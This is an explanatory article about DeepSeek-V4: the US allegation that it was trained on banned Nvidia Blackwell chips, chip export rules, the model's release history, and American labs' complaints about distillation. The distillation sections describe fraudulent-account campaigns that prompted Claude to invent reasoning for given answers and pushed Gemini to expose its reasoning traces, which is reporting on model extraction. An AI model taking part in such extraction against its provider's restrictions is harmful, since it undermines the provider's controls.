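# DeepSeek-V4: the model released after the February 2026 allegation about Blackwell chips

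## What did a US official say about DeepSeek's next model in February 2026?

DeepSeek-V4 is a family of large language models that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released as a preview on 24 April 2026. Two months earlier, on 23 February, an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips. Blackwell was Nvidia's most advanced generation of AI chips, and the United States banned shipping it to China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) also included claims about where the chips were, how DeepSeek would hide its use of them and what help it had drawn from American models. The public had not yet seen the model, so part of the account was prediction.

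### DeepSeek and its models

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer finances DeepSeek. In 2021, before the United States restricted exports of AI chips, the fund bought 10,000 Nvidia graphics processing units, the kind of chip most developers use to train and run their models. DeepSeek benefited from that stock, according to *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*, a December 2025 article on the trade site Techstrong.

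DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released models that rivalled some of the best American ones and said it had developed them for far less money. Investors had been betting that leading AI would need ever more of the most expensive chips. A cheap Chinese competitor made that look doubtful and unsettled markets. US officials also worried that China might catch up despite the export restrictions.

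DeepSeek did use Nvidia hardware for that breakthrough. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, DeepSeek trained R1, its best-known model at the time, on 2,048 H800 chips in two months. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market. Republican congressman John Moolenaar wrote in a letter that Nvidia also gave DeepSeek technical support, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

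DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, which are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. "Open weights" means that anyone can download these files, run the model and examine it. By late February 2026, people had downloaded DeepSeek's models more than 75 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to a follow-up Reuters story carried by The Standard in Hong Kong.

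To train a model, the developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next word or piece of a word across an enormous body of text, and keeps adjusting the weights to improve the predictions. For a leading model, this can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and it can use quite different chips from training. A developer could train a model on Nvidia hardware, adapt it to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and truthfully say that it runs on Huawei chips. A statement about "DeepSeek's chips" could therefore refer to the chips used for either training or inference.

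### The chips and the export rules

Nvidia's Hopper generation dates from 2022 and includes the H100, the H200 and the H800. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200. Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative to both.

In December 2025, Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. McGuire, who served on the National Security Council under President Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants the export controls kept, but his figures come largely from the two companies. He found that the best American chips had about five times the processing power of Huawei's best. He cited DeepSeek researchers' conclusion that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100. Huawei was also behind on quantity. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and people familiar with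 Huawei's plans put its output at 300,000 to 400,000, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of four to five million for his company. Huawei compares better on whole systems than on single chips. Tom's Hardware reported claims that Huawei's CloudMatrix, which links 384 Ascend chips, matches Nvidia's systems on some measures.

The United States has controlled exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, when it banned sales of anything as capable as Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls, and the rules in force in February 2026 were only weeks old. They stood in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The rule sorts chips by two numbers:

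- Total processing performance, which multiplies the operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 21,000.
- Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the chip and its memory. The limit is 6,500 gigabytes a second.

The H200 falls under both limits, and for such chips the bureau moved from a "presumption of denial" to judging each licence application on its merits. The B200 exceeds both limits, and the presumption of denial stayed for Blackwell chips, which in practice meant that licences would be refused. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), President Trump suggested in August 2025 that he might allow a scaled-down Blackwell for China, then changed his mind, saying that nobody "other than the United States" would have the most advanced chips.

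The bureau also kept the presumption of denial for exports to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever the chips would go. As McGuire explains, the controls let Chinese companies use American chips through a cloud provider but not own and operate them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a primer from the same month as the allegation, described remote access as "a path of least resistance" for buyers whom the rules shut out, and Congress was considering a bill to control it. The problem in the official's claim was therefore the presence of the chips in China. Training a model on Blackwell chips was not in itself a breach, since DeepSeek might have rented them abroad.

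Even the legal trade in Hopper chips had barely started. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The January rule capped a seller's shipments to China at half its shipments of the same chip to American users. It also required an independent American laboratory to test each shipment, and buyers to screen their own customers to prevent the Chinese military from using the chips remotely. Nvidia objected to the screening requirement as drafted. In early February it had still not accepted the terms on which the administration would let ByteDance, TikTok's owner, buy the H200, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026).

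On 24 February, the day after the Reuters story, a congresswoman asked David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, about H200 sales to China. "My understanding is that so far none have been sold," he answered, according to The Sun Daily's *No Nvidia H200 AI chips sold in China despite eased US rules* (2026). A day later Nvidia disclosed a licence to export a small number. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026), nobody knew whether Beijing would let them in.

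### What the official claimed

The official's account appeared across the two Reuters stories. Its claims are easier to assess separately because they differ in how firmly Reuters reported them and in what evidence could confirm or refute them.

| Claim | How Reuters put it | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model would come out as soon as the following week | As an expectation, in Reuters' own voice | The release date |
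| DeepSeek trained it on Blackwell chips | As a plain statement by the official | Technical traces in the model, purchase or customs records, an admission |
| The chips were in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China | "Likely" | An inspection, or records from the site |
| DeepSeek would remove technical indicators of American chips | As something the US government believed; in the follow-up, something DeepSeek "may seek" to do | The files DeepSeek published |
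| DeepSeek planned to say publicly that it had trained on Huawei chips | As a plan, in the follow-up only | DeepSeek's statements at the launch |
| The model relied on distillation of American models | "Likely" | Usage records at the American companies |

The expected release date was wrong, as V4 came out 60 days after the story. This barely weakens the other claims, because a company can delay a launch for many reasons after it finishes training the model.

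Reuters did not report what the "technical indicators" were, how many chips were involved, or whether the official meant that DeepSeek had used Blackwell for all of the training or only part of it. The claim could therefore describe a model trained on Blackwell from the start or one that used a borrowed rack of B200s only for the last few weeks of training.

Judging the claim about Huawei requires separating training from inference. In its follow-up, Reuters also reported, citing two other sources, that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks to make V4 run well on their processors. It had given no early access to Nvidia or AMD, the other large American maker of AI chips. This broke with normal practice, and Reuters could not establish the reason. The decision fits the official's story that DeepSeek wanted its model to look Chinese from end to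 end, but it fits equally well if DeepSeek really was moving its inference to Huawei chips. Huawei's early access is not evidence either way about which chips DeepSeek used for training.

Distillation ordinarily means sending a stronger model many questions and training another model to produce similar answers. Reuters instead described an older model evaluating the quality of a newer model's answers. Developers do use models as graders in this way, but a grader only judges answers, and the new model still has to find better ones itself. The official said DeepSeek had probably used models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which echoed earlier complaints from OpenAI and Anthropic. The distillation claim is independent of the claim about smuggled Blackwell chips, since either could be true without the other.

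### What the official withheld, and who answered

The official would not tell Reuters how the US government had got its information or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, saying only that American policy was "we're not shipping Blackwells to China." Reuters called the statement "U.S. government confirmation", which overstates the weight of one anonymous official's word without a supporting document. The official may well have been relaying solid intelligence, but a reader in February 2026 could not tell whether the official was just repeating earlier press reports. Outsiders had no technical evidence they could check until November 2026, when Unemployment Labs released *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis of published weights.

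Nvidia declined to comment on the story, and the Commerce Department and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not address the facts but said that Beijing opposed "drawing ideological lines" and "expansive use of export controls". The next day, at the foreign ministry's daily briefing, Reuters asked whether the account was accurate and whether Chinese firms had any lawful way to use Blackwell chips. The spokesperson replied, "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned", and referred to China's known position on American chip exports (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026*, 2026). No one on the Chinese side confirmed or denied the claim.

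The next day, 24 February, Bill Huizenga, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on South and Central Asia, opened a hearing on export enforcement by saying Reuters had reported that DeepSeek trained on "illegally smuggled" Blackwell chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). The official had declined to say how DeepSeek got the chips, so Huizenga either added the smuggling claim or was recalling earlier press reports.

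The witness that day was Peters, whose department had not answered Reuters. His written testimony, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), cited recent smuggling cases in Texas and Florida and did not mention DeepSeek. When a member asked him whether chip smuggling was happening, he said, "yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on", according to IANS's *Hill hearing chip smuggling is going on* (2026). This was an admission by a named official, but it was about smuggling in general.

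### The earlier report of smuggling

The first of these press reports was The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (2025), published on 10 December 2025, two days after Trump's H200 announcement. The American technology news site cited six people with knowledge of the matter, who said that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips and that the chips had entered China illegally.

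In the scheme they described, shell companies bought Nvidia servers for data centres in Southeast Asia, where the purchase was legal. Nvidia or its server makers installed and inspected the equipment. After the inspectors left, smugglers took the servers apart, moved the pieces through customs under false pretences and reassembled them in China. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, the operation relied on eight-chip servers because they are easier to transport and maintain than Nvidia's largest systems. Tom's Hardware added that some hardware crossed the border in suitcases.

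Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them. It called this kind of smuggling "far-fetched" but promised to pursue any tip it received. In this statement, Nvidia addressed only one way DeepSeek could have obtained Blackwell chips and did not deny that DeepSeek had them.

There were reasons to find the report plausible apart from its sources. In its paper on the V3.2 model, published that same month, DeepSeek said it planned to close the gap with the best American models by putting more computation into pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, which would require chips. According to reports in August 2025, DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia. The Decoder also noted that Blackwell has hardware suited to sparse attention, a technique DeepSeek uses to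 cut running costs by having the model do only part of the work at each step. All of this establishes a motive, but it does not show that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia.

The official's statement in February added a government source to The Information's six anonymous ones. The official also gave a location and said the model's training was finished, whereas the December report had described a model still in development. The official added nothing about the route into China described in that report and did not reveal where the information came from, so it was unclear whether the statement was independent evidence or repeated the same evidence.

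### The argument over selling chips to China

The story appeared during a dispute over the H200, and supporters of tighter restrictions immediately cited it. McGuire told Reuters that it showed "why exporting any AI chips to China is so dangerous". He argued that H200 licences depend on Chinese buyers promising to keep the chips away from the military, and that companies "brazenly violating" the existing rules could not be expected to honour new ones. This is a fair criticism of one part of the January rule. The rule's laboratory tests check what a chip can do before it leaves the United States. After that, compliance depends mostly on the buyer's promises, though the bureau reserves the right to verify them. But McGuire also treats the official's claim as proven and extends it from DeepSeek to China's leading AI companies as a group.

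Saif Khan, who also worked at the National Security Council under Biden and was lead author on the Institute for Progress paper about Hopper sales, said reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed a "massive shortfall" of Chinese-made chips. He said approving the H200 would be a lifeline for Chinese developers.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Nvidia's Huang argued that selling advanced chips to China removes the incentive for Huawei and others to catch up. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, cites Beijing's behaviour as support. After Washington allowed sales of the weaker H20 in August 2025, the Chinese government responded in September by forbidding its firms to buy from Nvidia. ITIF concluded that China would rather protect its chipmakers, so the American ban had been giving Beijing what it wanted. McGuire interpreted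 the same refusal as a bargaining tactic to get better chips.

Much of the disagreement is about whether Huawei can fill the gap within a few years. McGuire estimates that it cannot. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, far above public forecasts, its total computing power would be about 4 percent of Nvidia's in the first year and 2 percent in the second. Three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029. If those estimates are roughly right, Huawei poses little challenge for American sales to discourage, and DeepSeek would gain a great deal from those sales. The smuggling allegation, if true, supports the premise that Chinese chips fall short, since a company with enough good ones probably wouldn't go to such trouble to get American chips.

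The several thousand chips in The Information's account would matter enormously to one laboratory, but they are a small fraction of the three million in McGuire's scenario. That difference weakens the argument a supporter of sales could make, that if DeepSeek got Blackwells anyway, the ban was costing Nvidia revenue without keeping the chips out. The administration had not yet decided whether DeepSeek should be among the approved buyers of the H200, and the official would not say how the Blackwell allegation might affect that decision.

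## Which model did DeepSeek release, and when?

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4 as a preview on Friday 24 April 2026, 60 days after the Reuters report rather than the following week. DeepSeek (2026) announced two models, the large V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, and anyone could download both. The previous model in DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), its list of updates for developers, is V3.2, dated 1 December 2025.

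### From V3.2 to the launch

Most of the forecasts were wrong. On 9 January The Information wrote that V4 would come out in February and be strong at coding. Reuters relayed this in *DeepSeek to launch new AI model focused on coding in February* (Sharma, 2026) but could not verify it. People expected the release at the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February, according to Reuters' follow-up to the Blackwell story, *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say*.

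In February DeepSeek offered users only a test. From 11 February its website and app ran a new model structure with a context window of one million tokens, according to AAStocks' *DeepSeek Testing New Long-Text Model Structure With Unchanged API Service*. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Outside developers, whose software sends requests to DeepSeek's models through its API, still got V3.2, with a window of 128,000 tokens.

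Later rumours pointed to March. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 tests China’s AI ambitions against US rivals* reported that the Financial Times expected V4 before the Two Sessions, China's annual parliamentary meetings, which began on 4 March. On Monday 2 March, TechNode's *DeepSeek plans V4 multimodal model release this week, sources say* (2026) cited the same newspaper as saying that V4 would launch that week. Both articles said the model would generate images and video as well as text. DeepSeek did not launch V4 that week.

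Two false sightings followed. TechBriefly's *DeepSeek V4 and Tencent Hunyuan AI model set for April launch* (2026) reported that a "V4 Lite" appeared on DeepSeek's website on 9 March, but the change log lists no such model. Two days later an anonymous model, Hunter Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter, where developers can use many companies' models. Its profile listed a trillion parameters and a million-token window, close to what Chinese media expected of V4, and people speculated that DeepSeek was testing V4 in secret. The following week the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi said Hunter Alpha was an early build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro, as Reuters' *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reported.

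The April forecasts were more accurate. On 3 April The Information wrote that V4 was likely "in the next few weeks". On 8 April DeepSeek split its web chat into a quick mode and an expert mode, and many in the industry guessed that the expert mode ran a light test version of V4. By 10 April a Chinese outlet had reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told staff to expect a launch in late April, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026). Around the same time, AFP's *Waiting for DeepSeek* still described V4 as "nowhere in sight", but the late April forecast turned out to be right.

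DeepSeek's launch announcement gave no reason for the timing. A few days later, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, offered an explanation. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026), the account said that DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software to run well on Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) had earlier repeated a similar account from The Information, which described months of rewriting code and testing with Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer.

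The work with Huawei probably took months, but it may not be what delayed the launch. A state-affiliated account has an obvious interest in presenting a late product as a step towards self-reliance. DeepSeek may also have lacked the computing power to serve the model. Its platform went down for nearly 12 hours in late March, and at the launch the company said that limited capacity was restricting the V4-Pro service. That explanation is a guess, and none of these reports attributes the delay to a shortage of computing power.

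### What DeepSeek released

Both V4 models use a mixture of experts, a design in which the model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights, and uses 49 billion of them for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. The total determines how much memory a computer needs to hold the model, and the number used per token roughly determines how much computation each token requires.

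Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) confirmed on launch day that the weights for both Pro and Flash were on its site. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *DeepSeek V4* that the download was 865 gigabytes for Pro and 160 for Flash. He thought V4-Pro was the largest open-weights model so far, larger than Kimi K2.6, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, and more than twice the size of V3.2. He hoped to run a compressed version of Flash on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory.

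DeepSeek (2026) confirmed the release date in its technical documentation for V4 and put the weights and code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. The documentation lists text as the only modality, so either the Financial Times' sources were wrong about images and video or DeepSeek dropped those features. The million-token window did arrive, and DeepSeek made it the default across its services, using a new design that handles long texts more efficiently.

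Developers who don't want to run the model themselves can pay DeepSeek by the token. At launch, according to the prices Willison copied from DeepSeek's pricing page, a million tokens cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output with Flash, and $1.74 and $3.48 with Pro. OpenAI was charging $2.50 and $15 for GPT-5.4. Pro cost about twelve times as much as Flash, which DeepSeek attributed to "constraints in high-end compute capacity", Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported. DeepSeek said Pro's price could fall sharply once Huawei's new systems were running at scale in the second half of the year. By August, Pro cost exactly a quarter of its launch price.

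At the April launch, DeepSeek also redirected two older model names that developers used in their code, "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner", from V3.2 to V4-Flash. Under V3.2, the first had answered directly and the second had reasoned at length before answering. Software that still used either name therefore switched to V4-Flash automatically. DeepSeek said it would shut both names down after 15:59 UTC on 24 July.

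"Preview" meant that DeepSeek would continue training the models, but the weights and the API were open to everyone from the first day. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), calls both models preview versions, and the company replaced them over the summer. DeepSeek published the report with the weights in April, but it reached arXiv, the site where researchers post papers, only in June. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives 26 April as the submission date, but the paper's arXiv number is from June.

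### Later versions

DeepSeek released the finished V4-Flash on 31 July as V4-Flash-0731. The release slightly missed a mid-July target and did not include the finished Pro, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026). According to DeepSeek's change log, this version keeps the preview's architecture and size and "was only re-post-trained". Post-training is the stage after pre-training in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. V4-Flash-0731 therefore has the same pre-training as the preview, so any finding about which chips DeepSeek used for that pre-training applies to both versions.

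DeepSeek followed with V4-Pro-0813 on 13 August. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) gives the same date for the weights on Hugging Face and says that the model supersedes the preview. It also describes an added module for speculative decoding, in which a small component drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. This module may explain why the model grew slightly, to 1.7 trillion parameters and 893 gigabytes according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026). DeepSeek had said that only the post-training was new in Flash, but it did not say this about Pro. On 21 August it added an experimental version of V4-Flash that could interpret images.

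The next model, V4.1-Flash, was a bigger change. DeepSeek (2026) released it on 10 September with 552 billion parameters, built-in image understanding and a new architecture that uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The weights are again under the MIT licence, as Carl Franzen (2026) noted in VentureBeat. Despite its name, V4.1-Flash needed its own pre-training run, not just more post-training of V4-Flash, because it has a different architecture and nearly twice the parameters. DeepSeek also credits "new pretraining methods" for part of its performance. Evidence about the chips used for V4 therefore does not apply to V4.1.

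| Version | Released in 2026 | Total parameters | Price per million tokens, input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash (preview) | 24 April | 284 billion | $0.14 and $0.28 |
| V4-Pro (preview) | 24 April | 1.6 trillion | $1.74 and $3.48 at launch, later $0.435 and $0.87 |
| V4-Flash-0731 | 31 July | 304 billion as listed on Hugging Face | $0.22 and $0.66 off-peak, from 16 August |
| V4-Pro-0813 | 13 August | 1.7 trillion as listed on Hugging Face | $0.66 and $1.98 off-peak, from 16 August |
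| V4.1-Flash | 10 September | 552 billion | $0.15 and $0.60 off-peak |

In mid-August DeepSeek began charging double its off-peak prices during peak hours. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists these as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays, which is the working day in China. Output from V4-Pro cost $3.96 during peak hours, more than at launch, and Flash had become more expensive at any hour.

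DeepSeek at first planned to send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from 14 September until V4.1-Pro was ready, but gave no date for V4.1-Pro. After users objected, it kept V4-Pro running with billing unchanged. DeepSeek released an update, V4.1-Flash-1017, on 17 October. By mid-November, the change log still did not list V4.1-Pro.

### Was V4 the model the official meant?

Reuters's 23 February story referred to DeepSeek's "latest AI model", set for release as soon as the following week, but did not name V4. The follow-up a few days later named V4 as the next major update and reported the official's claim as relating to that model, though it did not quote the official using the name.

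The dates support this reading. 23 February was a Monday, so "next week" meant the week of 2 March, when the Financial Times' sources expected V4. No report mentions another major DeepSeek model due that week that the official could have meant. The change log lists no new model between V3.2 and V4, and Willison, who follows these releases closely, also named V3.2 and its Speciale variant as the last before V4.

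The strongest alternative to V4 is the long-context model that DeepSeek was testing from 11 February. Baptista's launch-day summary attributes that model's million-token window to V3, so it may have been an extended V3, but it may equally have been an early V4. Either way, users already had access to it when the official spoke, which fits badly with a model still awaiting release. "V4 Lite", if it existed, was part of the V4 family, and Hunter Alpha was Xiaomi's model.

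Other writers also identified the model in the allegation as V4. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, an article published before the launch, reports the official as saying that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* says that DeepSeek "likely trained V4" on smuggled Blackwells. These articles add little evidence, because both could be following Reuters.

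A more serious doubt is whether the V4 of February was the V4 released in April. It probably was, since no source suggests that DeepSeek discarded a model trained on Blackwell and trained another before the launch. By late February, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers already had early access to V4 so that they could tune their software for it. Starting again would have put that work at risk and used up scarce computing power. Sixty days might have been enough time, though, as DeepSeek says that pre-training V3, the model on which it built R1, took less than two months. DeepSeek quite likely did more post-training in March and April, but that would not change which chips it had used for pre-training.

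The identification of V4 as the model the official meant is therefore about as firm as it can be without the official's confirmation. But the official spoke of one model, and DeepSeek released two, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. Each had its own pre-training run, so the claim could be true of only one of them.

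## How were Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported to be preparing?

The claim that all three companies were preparing for DeepSeek's release comes from *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, a short article published in late February 2026 by the AI news site The Decoder. Most of the article retells the Reuters story, but it adds that the three companies had been complaining about Chinese startups distilling their models, and that OpenAI had just played down a well-known coding benchmark. The Decoder took this as a sign that DeepSeek was about to deliver strong results at very low prices.

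The Decoder quoted nobody at the companies and cited no source inside them. Its headline was confident, but it was guessing from "the timing of these leaks". OpenAI and Google had each complained on 12 February, and Anthropic's complaint and OpenAI's benchmark post both appeared on 23 February, the day of the Reuters story. The timing fits, because many people expected V4 around the Lunar New Year, which fell between those dates. But the content of what the three companies published is better evidence than the timing, because from January to April someone was nearly always forecasting V4 within weeks, and almost anything published that winter would have come shortly before an expected launch.

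### The complaints about distillation

OpenAI made its complaint of 12 February in a memo to the House Select Committee on China, which Moolenaar chairs. The memo was titled *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*, according to *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), written testimony that Yusuf Mahmood gave to the same committee in April. Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump.

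OpenAI told the committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions by using third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. It also said that the employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) said OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of using these answers to train "the next generation" of R1, which plausibly means V4. Mahmood reports that, according to OpenAI, developers no longer just copied answers but also used its models to filter training data and stand in for human feedback.

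In the memo, OpenAI told lawmakers to expect more model releases around the Lunar New Year, according to AIgazine's *OpenAI warns Congress China distilling AI models to catch up*. AIgazine is a weak source, and it credits its account to Mario Nawfal, a social media commentator. If this is right, OpenAI was warning Congress ahead of a wave of Chinese models, of which DeepSeek's was the most anticipated.

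OpenAI had other reasons to write, though. It had been making this complaint for a year. After R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek had taken OpenAI's data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. The committee was receptive, having concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very likely used unlawful distillation to build R1. The memo also covered China's construction of power plants and the growth of ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Free Chinese models threaten OpenAI's subscriptions regardless of when the next one is released. OpenAI seems to have been lobbying about its competition with China in general, with DeepSeek as the best-known example.

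Google's complaint, on the same day, has much less to do with DeepSeek. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a rise in "model extraction", Google's term for distillation without permission. The attackers often wanted Gemini's reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Google normally shows users only a summary. In one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, the attackers told Gemini to think in the same language as the user's question. Google inferred that they wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and said its systems had caught the attempt in real time.

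Google did not say who was behind this campaign, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) pointed out within a day. It attributed extraction attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world. Google mentioned DeepSeek only in a list of chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, whose public chat links scammers had used to spread malicious instructions. It named several Chinese hacking groups for using Gemini in espionage and hacking, but not for copying it.

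The Decoder's statement that Google was complaining about Chinese startups therefore goes further than Google did. The same mistake reached Congress. Mahmood cited Google's report as an accusation against Chinese companies, and so did Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Toner said that all three American companies had detected attacks by Chinese firms. The report's date also has an ordinary explanation, since the report belongs to a regular series on how criminals and governments misuse AI and updated an edition from November 2025. Of the four acts, Google's report is the hardest to see as preparation for V4.

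Anthropic gave the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic did not define "exchange", but it presumably means one request and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
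| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agents that use tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Agents that write code and use tools |

Anthropic's post listed DeepSeek first, but DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges. Anthropic said that Moonshot had used hundreds of the 24,000 accounts but gave no figures for the other two companies, so outsiders cannot tell how many DeepSeek used.

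Since Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, the companies went through resellers, who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Anthropic said it recognised DeepSeek's traffic by its identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods, and traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Some of the prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. Repeating this many times produces worked examples from which another model can learn to reason.

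Anthropic did not mention V4, say when DeepSeek's exchanges took place, or report a link between them and a particular model in training. It could make that link for MiniMax because it caught the company's campaign while it was still running, compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude model's release.

Anthropic, which supports export controls, also argued that fast progress in China was misleading people into thinking the controls had failed, when some of that progress came from American models. It added that distilling on this scale takes advanced chips. That is only partly convincing, because sending questions to Claude takes hardly any computing power on the sender's side, and the chips are needed later, to train on the answers. The post came out the day before the House hearing on export enforcement.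 Anthropic may have had that hearing or V4 in mind, or neither.

### The coding benchmark

OpenAI also stopped reporting its models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of a bug or a missing feature and must change the code, and automated tests that it can't see check the result. OpenAI helped to create the set in 2024, and developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they launched a model. On 23 February, OpenAI explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and asked other developers to stop reporting the scores too.

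A cynical explanation is that OpenAI wanted to discredit the best-known coding test in case DeepSeek was about to announce a score close to OpenAI's. The Information had reported in January that V4 would be strong at coding.

The reasons OpenAI gave are good ones, however. It took 138 of the 500 problems, or 27.6 percent, which its older model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138, or about 82 problems. Most of the faults were in the tests:

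- In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that the description had never specified. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a correct solution with any other name failed.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra features that the description had left out. One task described a single mathematical bug, but its tests covered three.
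- The remaining 5.1 percent had assorted other problems.

The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. Models tended to fail these problems, so one would expect more of them to have bad tests. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the full set, which is still enough to matter for the highest-scoring models. A model that solved every sound problem but none of the faulty ones would score about 84 percent. The best published score had reached 80.9 percent, after rising only six points in six months.

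The other fault was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions during training, so a higher score could reflect more memorization of the test. OpenAI tested for this by using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini could reproduce details of a task and its solution when given only the problem's identification number.

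OpenAI didn't mention DeepSeek in the post, and its criticism applied equally to its own scores. It had also been reporting scores on a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, for some months, so it had begun the change before the week in which the Financial Times' sources expected V4. Epoch AI, an independent research group that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI may have been glad of the timing, but the test needed replacing anyway.

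### Was there any direct report of preparations?

No known report describes Google, OpenAI or Anthropic moving a launch, changing a price or planning a response because V4 was coming. OpenAI used its memo, which was partly about DeepSeek, to lobby for help against distillation, such as government-supported industry standards. It would have wanted that help even if DeepSeek had never released another model.

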